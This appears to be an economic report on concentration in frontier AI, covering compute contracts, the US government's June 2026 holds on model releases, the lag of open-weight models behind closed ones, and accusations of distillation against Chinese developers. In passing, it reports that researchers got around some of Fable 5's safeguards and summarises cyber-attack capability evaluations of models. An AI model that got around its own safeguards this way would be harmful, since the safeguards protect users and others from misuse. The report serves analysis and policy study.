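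Only customers who could pay for more inference would get a more capable system. Ord noted in 2025 that OpenAI already charged ten times as much for the version of its models that used the most compute. If the stock of chips stayed the same, using ten times as much compute per answer would also mean running a tenth as many copies of the model. A university could then have formal access to the same model as a bank but be unable to afford its best answers. The companies that own the chips would gain, since developers would depend on them for every answer as well as for training. Concentration might therefore fall among model developers and rise among cloud providers.

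Ord also considered using inference to train new models. A developer could have a model work on difficult problems for a long time, train a new model to produce answers of the same quality quickly, and repeat the process. This is how DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became far stronger than any human Go player. When developers use inference this way, it becomes part of the fixed cost of development, and the advantage of large developers grows again. Outsiders might also be slow to learn how capable the latest model was, because the developer could go through many rounds before releasing anything.

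Since Ord wrote, developers have added ways to use more compute at inference. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced a setting that gives GPT-5.6 Sol the most time to reason, and another that puts several agents to work on one task. But large pretraining runs have continued, including the one that Anthropic has put off until January. Serving the hardest tasks has become more expensive while training has not become cheap, so smaller developers have gained less than they would in the case Ord described.

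### What cloud owners and model developers can refuse each other

In the contracts through which OpenAI and Anthropic rent their compute, the cloud owner may invest in the developer, the developer promises to rent capacity, and the two share income from selling the models.

Until recently, Microsoft had the strongest such hold over a frontier developer. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's cloud business in late 2025, and OpenAI promised to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft was to keep exclusive access to OpenAI's models until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined point at which AI would match people at most work.

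The two companies removed that exclusivity in April 2026. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership*, OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud, so Microsoft can no longer keep them off its competitors' clouds, although they will normally appear first on Azure. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, so OpenAI cannot easily cut it off from them. Microsoft no longer shares revenue with OpenAI, but OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share until 2030, up to a fixed total. Investors seem to have seen the new terms as a loss for Microsoft. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* reported that Microsoft's shares fell by about 3%, while those of Amazon and Google's parent company rose slightly.

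Anthropic has spread its business more widely. Its investors include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Fortune (2026). Its two largest compute deals are with Amazon, reportedly worth nearly $100 billion, and with Google, reportedly for up to a million of Google's own chips. Cape Fear Advisors pieced these details together from suppliers' filings and press reports in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The three big cloud companies also sell Claude to their customers and keep part of the price. Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and the cloud companies' share as an expense, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Amazon can therefore earn money from renting chips to Anthropic, from its share of Claude sales and from a rise in the value of its investment.

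A cloud owner with its own models could refuse to rent chips to a rival developer. Economists call this foreclosure, and INET warned of it in 2024. Google competes with Anthropic but still rents it chips. Refusing would cost Google the rent and probably send Anthropic to Amazon or Microsoft. Competition between clouds therefore protects developers, but this protection weakens when no other cloud has chips to spare. The rental market may already be highly concentrated.

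Anthropic's contract with SpaceX gives a supplier more direct power. It runs to May 2029, but either side can cancel it, with 90 days' notice according to the investment firm InterCapital. The payments, at $1.25 billion a month, equal more than a third of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX, a competitor, could therefore withdraw a large part of Anthropic's compute in about the time a big training run takes. SpaceX would lose $15 billion a year by doing so, and Anthropic could also cancel, leaving SpaceX with two partly empty data centres.

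Signing a contract does not guarantee computing capacity. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes between capacity that a developer has contracted for and capacity that has power, permits and working machines. If a supplier finishes a building late, the developer has a legal claim but no chips to train on. Using several suppliers reduces this risk but requires adapting software to different chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, which a small developer would struggle to afford.

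### Developers as gatekeepers

A company that trains a closed model decides who can use it and on what terms. For example, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme, and offered everyone else Fable 5.

Developers can also withhold a product because it threatens their own business. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, recalls that AT&T, which had a monopoly on long-distance calls in the United States, invented the answering machine and the speakerphone but did not release them because it feared they would hurt its business. AT&T could do this because customers had nowhere else to go. A frontier developer that withheld a model today would lose customers to a competitor within weeks and would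 still have to recover its training costs, so commercial withholding is less likely while several developers have similarly capable models. Withholding a model for safety also denies people access, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer's motive is safety or profit.

Many companies buy access to a model and build products on it, and the model's developer may sell a competing product. Ramzanali and Wheeler point out that nearly all the companies in a 2025 intake of the startup programme Y Combinator depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. In mid-2025 Anthropic, which had its own coding tool, Claude Code, cut off access to Claude for Windsurf, a popular coding tool, after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company moving towards a rival.

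Ramzanali and Wheeler propose a rule that would bar developers from discriminating unjustly on price, speed or quality, cutting off customers for competing with them, or using customers' data to copy their products. They compare models with railways and telephone networks, which had to serve everyone on equal terms. The comparison is weakened by the fact that a farmer often had only one railway, while Windsurf had several models to choose from. But switching still takes time and loses customers, and a startup whose product depends on one model's strengths may not survive it. Having three developers to choose from would also help little if all three adopted the same policy towards competitors.

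Such a rule would also have to deal with customers who use a model to build a rival one. Anthropic had a policy under which it could secretly make Claude's answers worse for users who appeared to be training competing models. It reversed the policy after researchers objected, mainly because users were not told. Konwinski argues more broadly that Anthropic had assumed the decision was its to make. A developer has an obvious interest in preventing others from copying its work, but without an outside check it also decides which research counts as copying, and Anthropic could mistake an academic testing Claude for a competitor.

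### The US government and the June 2026 releases

In June 2026 the US government delayed wide access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, using a binding order in one case and a request in the other.

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they would choose together with the government. The public could wait longer than 30 days, since the partners would get the model first. The order expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

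Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, and the export control order came three days later. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not mention American users, but it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so the company switched the models off for everyone.

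Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker models on the market could do the same things, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the problem, and the government did not publish its evidence. Amazon was Anthropic's investor, its main cloud supplier and a seller of Claude, so the restriction cost Amazon money too. There is no sign that Amazon acted to harm a competitor. Still, a cloud host that tests the models it sells can affect access to them through the government as well as through its contracts.

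The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it. If a model earns most of its revenue within about three months, Anthropic lost roughly a fifth of that time, though it could still sell its older models. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing and a significant amount of compute.

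Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI confirmed the next day that it was starting with a small group "at their request", but said such a process should not become the long-term default. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reported that general release would follow on 9 July, after the White House had cleared it.

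OpenAI called its arrangement voluntary (Fortune, 2026), and it had no legal duty to agree. But the government had just taken a competitor's best model off the market with an order that took effect the same day, which gave OpenAI good reason to accept a two-week delay. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. That is a fair description of how it worked for GPT-5.6, even though the executive order rules out compulsory licensing.

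The limits applied to releases, not research. In an exchange reproduced in *The Once and Future Fable 4*, Kevin Bryan remarked that the industry could still develop models, and Ball agreed that development might even speed up. A developer that cannot sell a new model can train the next one on the chips it had set aside for customers. This was less true for Anthropic, because the order also kept its foreign employees from using the models in their work.

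Agencies finished the framework by 1 August but did not publish it. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had previewed it to a selected group of technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the government to release the text, but it was still secret in mid-October. A developer that knows what the reviewers look for can plan its tests and launch date, while a small one may learn the rules only when it breaks them. But the government's restrictions in June applied to two of the three leading developers, so the system has burdened the largest companies too.

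Customers and investors mostly complained about unpredictability. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but said that building was hard "when there's a moving target". The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the delays very bad news for investors, who might value AI companies less if the government could hold back their best products. Lower valuations would make it harder to raise money for chips, especially for companies without another source of income, such as advertising.

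### Falling prices and new competitors

Concentration is far from complete. Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot released low-priced models within eight days in July 2026, according to Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*. SpaceX's Grok 4.5 cost less than half as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and was competitive on coding tests. Big Technology suggested that the number of frontier developers might eventually be six or more instead of two or three, which would cut everyone's margins. The investor Gavin Baker thought this would benefit chip makers, cloud companies and software firms because they do better when models are cheap.

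By November these competitors had lowered prices but had not taken the lead. In a similar earlier case, 14 companies had beaten the original GPT-4 by October 2024, according to INET, but few of them went on to lead.

Low prices may also not last. In what economists call Bertrand competition, firms selling the same product undercut one another until the price is no higher than the cost of serving one more customer. INET reported in 2024 that leading AI developers were barely covering their variable costs. Customers gain, but nobody earns back the cost of training at that price. Developers then need investors or another business to cover the losses. Google and Meta have advertising, which gives them an advantage over Anthropic and OpenAI in a long price war. If the independent developers gave up or merged with a hyperscaler, the price war would leave the market more concentrated.

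Two of July's three challengers, Meta and SpaceX, already owned some of the world's largest collections of AI chips, so their entry confirms that competing takes a lot of compute. Moonshot does not fit this pattern as well. It works under US export controls and has far less compute, yet it planned to publish the parameters of its new model, Kimi K3. Once it did, any cloud company could sell access without paying Moonshot's training costs, which would push the price down towards the cost of running the model. But Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which makes it expensive to run, so most of its users will have to rent chips.

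## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Open-weight models are the cheapest rivals to closed ones, so the number of months by which they trail roughly limits how long a developer can charge a premium for a new closed model. Estimates of this lag vary widely. One model was an estimated two months behind on one set of tests and eight months behind on another.

### Turning scores into months

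To measure the lag, a researcher takes an open-weight model's score on a test and finds the date when a closed model first scored at least as well. The lag is the time since that date.

In Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.60. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored slightly lower, at 150.00. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored higher, at 153.45. Kimi K2.6 was therefore about five months (153 days) behind when it came out.

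An open-weight model's lag is smallest on release day and grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model replaces it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied the same method to the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind by 3 December.

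Scores also have margins of error, so Epoch AI recalculates its index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples. This can change the measured lag a lot. Kimi K2.6's plausible range was 148 to 159 and Gemini 3 Pro's was 151 to 161, so the two probably count as equals. If Kimi K2.6 also counted as equal to GPT-5.2 but not to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, its lag on release day would be 74 days instead of 153.

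### Results from October 2025 to December 2026

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3), or 7 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index. The gap varied widely. Open-weight models took about 14 months to match GPT-4, with DeepSeek-V2, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model in the summer of 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

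In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since the start of the year. This does not prove that the lag had grown, because the October study averaged over score levels and the May study averaged over days, and four months is well inside October's interval. The four-month figure may be too low, since the best ECI score has been rising by about 14 points a year, which makes 8 points nearly seven months of progress. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average rose to six months.

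The lag is longer for some skills. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October 2026, and that it matched what the best closed models had scored six to seven months earlier. A September entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses 60 photos from three IKEA furniture builds. Scores on that test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months. At a steady pace, a seven-month lag would equal about 36 percentage points.

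In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a shorter cyber lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

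AISI warned that open-weight models might not match the jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April. The next test supported the warning. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. On a separate test of 41 browser flaws, the American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none. But in September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) said that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", five months after Anthropic had announced that model. The paper judged whether GLM-5.3 could build a complete attack on its own, which a model can do while still scoring lower overall.

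The newest general measurement is Raschka's, from 3 December. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337. Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged by 93 days, about half the 177-day lag of Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Flagship open-weight models have not moved steadily closer to the frontier. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it was released in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

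### Why the measurements disagree

Estimates of the gap differ most for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it was about level with closed models released two months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and some of the tests were not public. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each of three models solved on six of the tests.

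| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles (mostly secret) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (secret) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Hacking challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Fixing bugs in public code | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| School mathematics competition | 96 | 95 | 96 |

DeepSeek's model was far behind on the top three tests and close on the other three. This is partly because the mathematics and science tests had become so easy that they could no longer separate the models. Another reason is probably that developers tune their models to public tests. They can train a model on tasks similar to those in a well-known benchmark, and copies of the questions can end up in the training data. A secret test largely prevents both. Closed developers can tune to public tests too, but Epoch AI thinks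 open-weight developers do it more aggressively.

CAISI combines its tests with a method from school examinations, item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θ and each task *j* a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI then rescales the abilities so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point lead multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

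An average like this depends on which tests go into it. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) found that the average lag across 18 benchmarks had been flat at just under five months. Dborin also extended the trend of one popular index, which put the lag at zero on 3 December 2026, but did not take that forecast very seriously. That date has now come, and Raschka's figure for it was 93 days.

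An average also hides a model's worst results, which is why Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, argues against averaging. For example, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible part of websites, in tests by the evaluator Arena. Kimi K3 therefore appears to have closed the gap in web design, but not in the network attack.

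All these lags also measure the age of the closed models that today's open-weight models can match. A buyer may care more about how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed models. That wait could be much longer than the current lag if closed models have just made a large jump, and nobody can measure it until it is over.

The comparison covers only models that outsiders can test, and companies hold back stronger ones. Release dates also don't account for the time closed developers spend on testing. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. If an open-weight developer publishes its model as soon as training ends, its research team is months further behind the closed developer's than the release dates suggest.

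Some errors make open-weight models look weaker than they are. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of them and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that the model's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. These effects look small compared with the difference between a two-month lag and an eight-month lag.

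CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Cloutier and colleagues used different tests and found that GLM-5.2 had just passed GPT-5.2. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, had placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would make the lag two months at most. Six months is more believable, since neither CAISI nor Cloutier's group was selling the model.

### A gap that opens and closes

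Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis think it is a mistake to draw one trend through all these years, because each benchmark suits the models of its time. They divide the period since 2022 into three eras, each with its own tests. In every era, a closed developer finds a new way to improve models and jumps ahead. Other developers then work out the method, copy it and close the gap.

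In the early scaling era, developers built larger models and trained them on more data. In 2023 Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 on the firm's scale, against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 20 months after OpenAI first released GPT-3.5. By December DeepSeek V3 had nearly matched GPT-4o, the era's last frontier model. OpenAI had spent much of that time making GPT-4 cheaper and faster instead of smarter, so open-weight developers caught up with a frontier that had barely advanced.

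The reasoning era began on 12 September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview, which worked through a problem at length before answering. On one set of tests, DeepSeek-R1 came close four months later, and an updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. On Raschka's index, which uses different tests, the original R1 caught up with o1-preview after 130 days.

In the current agentic era, models carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a programmer's terminal. Cloutier and colleagues date this era from Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6 passed that model 4.8 months later. They conclude that the time to catch up has halved in each era.

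Three eras are not much evidence for a law, and the catch-up time for the last era depends on which closed model is the starting point. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on the paper's own tests, and open-weight models needed six months to pass it. Closed developers have also been releasing models faster, on average every 213 days in the early scaling era, every 120 in the reasoning era and every 51 in the agentic era. Measured in these release intervals, open-weight developers took about 2.8, 2.2 and 2.9 intervals to catch up, so by that measure they are no closer than they were in 2024. Catching up with the first model of an era also does not mean catching up with the leader. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

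### What a few months mean for a buyer

Many tasks gain little from quality beyond a certain level, so once an open-weight model reaches that level, buyers can stop paying for a frontier model. AISI compared costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for the open-weight GLM-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro.

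The saving from using an open-weight model looks much smaller when the alternative is a cheap closed model. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of similar ability. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven tests, but its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. Much of the pressure on prices at this level of ability may therefore come from the closed developers' own smaller models.

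For long tasks the lag matters more. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data to estimate a lag of 4.4 months. Closed models' task length doubled about every 5.5 months, so the lag is worth a factor of

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

If the best closed model can manage 12-hour tasks, the best open-weight model can manage tasks of about seven hours. Mozilla says that either kind is good enough for tasks under eight hours. That is generous, since a model still fails half the time on tasks at the limit of its range. The same lag creates a larger capability gap when progress is faster. If task length doubled every three months, a 4.4-month lag would mean that the best closed model could manage tasks nearly 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight model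 could.

Buyers seem to be split between open-weight and closed models. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but they still preferred Fable 5 for daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better products around it. They also report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day in August, twice what OpenAI's service for software developers had handled at the end of March. Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, still pays for the best closed model, and notes that many companies set up an open-weight model once and never replace it. A shorter lag would do little for those companies, because they have stopped following the frontier.

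### Why the lag can last while the compute gap widens

The leading American companies have far more compute than open-weight developers, and the hyperscalers' share of the world total has been rising. Lambert suggests that this does not make open-weight models fall steadily further behind, because performance grows with the logarithm of compute, so each further gain requires multiplying the compute used.

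Suppose that performance depends on compute alone, that closed developers train with *k* times as much as open ones, and that both multiply their compute by *g* every year. The lag in months is then

L = 12 × log k / log g

Frontier training compute has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, open models trail by 12 months if closed developers use 4 times as much compute as open developers, and by 18 months if they use 8 times as much. Each further doubling adds six months.

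Even so, this formula predicts a much longer lag than anyone has measured. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴, about 86 times fewer. For that ratio, the formula predicts a lag of more than three years, but Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4's ECI score in less than seven months.

Better methods must account for most of the difference. Kimi K2.5 took about a quarter of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-4 and scored 22 points higher. Such methods spread through published research and through staff who change employers, and followers can skip many of the leader's failed experiments. Lambert adds that Chinese developers build openly on one another's work. Open-weight developers can also distil closed models, though Lambert expects this to matter less as models do more of their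 training by practising tasks themselves. In February 2026, Lambert forecast that the best open-weight models would stay six to nine months behind.

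## How much open-weight models depend on distillation

Open-weight developers have a small fraction of the leading companies' compute, yet Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that their models trailed by only about four months. They have stayed this close partly through their own research and partly by distilling closed models. The more they depend on distillation, the more the leading companies could widen the gap by guarding their outputs better.

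### What a student model learns from its teacher

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model. Developers routinely distill their own models. OpenAI's "mini" models, for example, learned from larger ones and are cheaper to run. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns to copy a model's abilities without permission.

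A language model gives every possible next token a probability. In the original form of distillation, the student learns to match all those probabilities. Training reduces the quantity

−Σ p_T(x) · log p_S(x)

where p_T(x) is the teacher's probability for token x, p_S(x) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the teacher gives "river" 70% and "stream" 25%, the student learns both numbers from one example. Someone who merely buys answers sees the single token the teacher chose, so the student can only learn to make "river" more likely. It would need many similar examples to learn that "stream" was a good second choice. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that most public talk of distillation means this looser kind.

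According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Chinese companies collected step-by-step reasoning, grades for other answers, and material for reinforcement learning tasks, as well as final answers. Developers use answers and reasoning for supervised fine-tuning, in which the student practises predicting the teacher's text, much as it predicted web pages during pretraining. They use grades for reinforcement learning, in which the teacher scores the student's own attempts.

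A model's reasoning is especially valuable for distillation because it shows each step towards an answer, which for a hard mathematics problem may be a single number. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore don't show customers the full reasoning.

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the reasoning model R1, tested how well R1's abilities would transfer to smaller models by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. The table shows results compiled by Epoch AI on a hard mathematics competition (AIME), easier mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

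| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model kept 86% of its teacher's score on the easier math test but only 36% on the competition test. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities. An open-weight developer therefore has to pretrain a large model before distillation can bring that model close to the frontier.

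Distilled models also tend to have weaker factual knowledge, since a few billion tokens of worked problems contain only a small part of what the teacher model knows. Skills for long tasks are also hard to copy. Lambert, cited by Epoch AI, argues that a model usually has to learn them by trial and error in large-scale reinforcement learning, which requires practice environments and a lot of compute.

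Anthropic found in its own research that general reasoning transfers from the teacher model to the student. A student could become better at dangerous biology or hacking even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about either, although Anthropic gave no figures for the gain. The teacher's safeguards do not transfer with the reasoning.

### Other ways knowledge reaches followers

A follower can learn from a leader without training on the leader's outputs, which economists call a spill-over. The follower may read published research, hire the leader's staff or use public code and data. Sometimes it is enough to know that something can be done. A small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of the release of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, when DeepMind had published only an outline of its method. On one measure of accuracy,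 RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% to AlphaFold 2's 90.2%, using roughly half the compute. Epoch AI also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of the announcement of o1.

These spill-overs also help the leaders, who read the open-weight developers' papers and can hire their researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power, and most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay. Staff movement may therefore favour the companies with the most compute.

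Developers trailing the leaders also keep up by buying training data. According to Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects AI, the leading American developers pay enormous sums for new datasets and practice environments, which followers, often in China, later buy at a steep discount. Lambert concludes that followers' methods of keeping up change constantly, so stopping one might have less effect than expected.

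Stolen weights would transfer far more than any of these, because a thief would have the whole model, including its factual knowledge, and could run it without training anything. The 2026 distillation accusations are about model outputs. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI said the operators had not broken its encryption, compromised a database or gained direct access to stored conversations.

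Some uses of a closed model are hard to classify as distillation. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of using Claude to build its own AI infrastructure and to help develop its reinforcement learning environments. This work would speed up Alibaba's research even if no Qwen model ever trained on Claude's answers.

### How much compute distillation saves

In an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI asked whether followers could make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, combined. Epoch AI estimated that distillation can make a follower's compute go several times as far, but probably not ten times, though it called this estimate weak.

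Distillation appears to have saved the Qwen students a lot of pretraining compute. They matched models trained with several times as much on the science questions, and with hundreds of times as much or more on the easier mathematics. But these tests are narrow. For broader ability, Epoch AI looked at Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while using a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers had also improved other parts of the training, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving.

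OpenAI's mini models are another rough guide. Judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters than their teachers, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. But users casually comparing two answers may not notice missing knowledge, and the mini models do much worse on some benchmarks. The Olmo figure is for training data and the mini figure is for parameters, and neither converts neatly into compute.

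Suppose distillation makes compute go three times as far. Frontier training compute grows about fourfold a year, so a threefold saving is worth

12 × log 3 / log 4 ≈ 9.5 months

of compute growth. If better methods also tripled the value of each unit of compute every year, effective compute would grow twelvefold and the saving would be worth 5.3 months. Without distillation, then, a four-month lag might be nine months or more. This is probably too high, since the same kind of calculation predicted a lag of more than three years for Kimi K2.5, which was less than seven months behind.

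### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. Anthropic traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched data from the Moonshot requests to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

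In April Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, took up the complaint in a memo. He argued that foreign developers could use these campaigns to release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Anthropic's September report named seven Chinese companies and gave figures for five. The daily averages below treat May to July as 92 days.

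| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 0.4 million | 20,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, almost 12 times the February total. Alibaba accounts for four-fifths of them. Anthropic gave no totals for the other two companies, but it said that SenseTime's training material included transcripts bought from third-party vendors, and that MiniMax had set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect customers' conversations with American models.

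An exchange does not necessarily become a training example. In one ten-day period Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's, and Anthropic established only that Moonshot had saved some of these exchanges. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it already had. But Anthropic can count only the traffic it detects on its own models, so its figures leave out conversations with OpenAI's or Google's models and transcripts that companies buy. Outsiders cannot check any of the numbers, and Anthropic, which sells a competing product and supports export controls on chips, benefits if people believe Chinese progress depends on Claude. The details about accounts, dates and staff are still strong evidence that the campaigns happened, but they do not show how much the resulting models improved.

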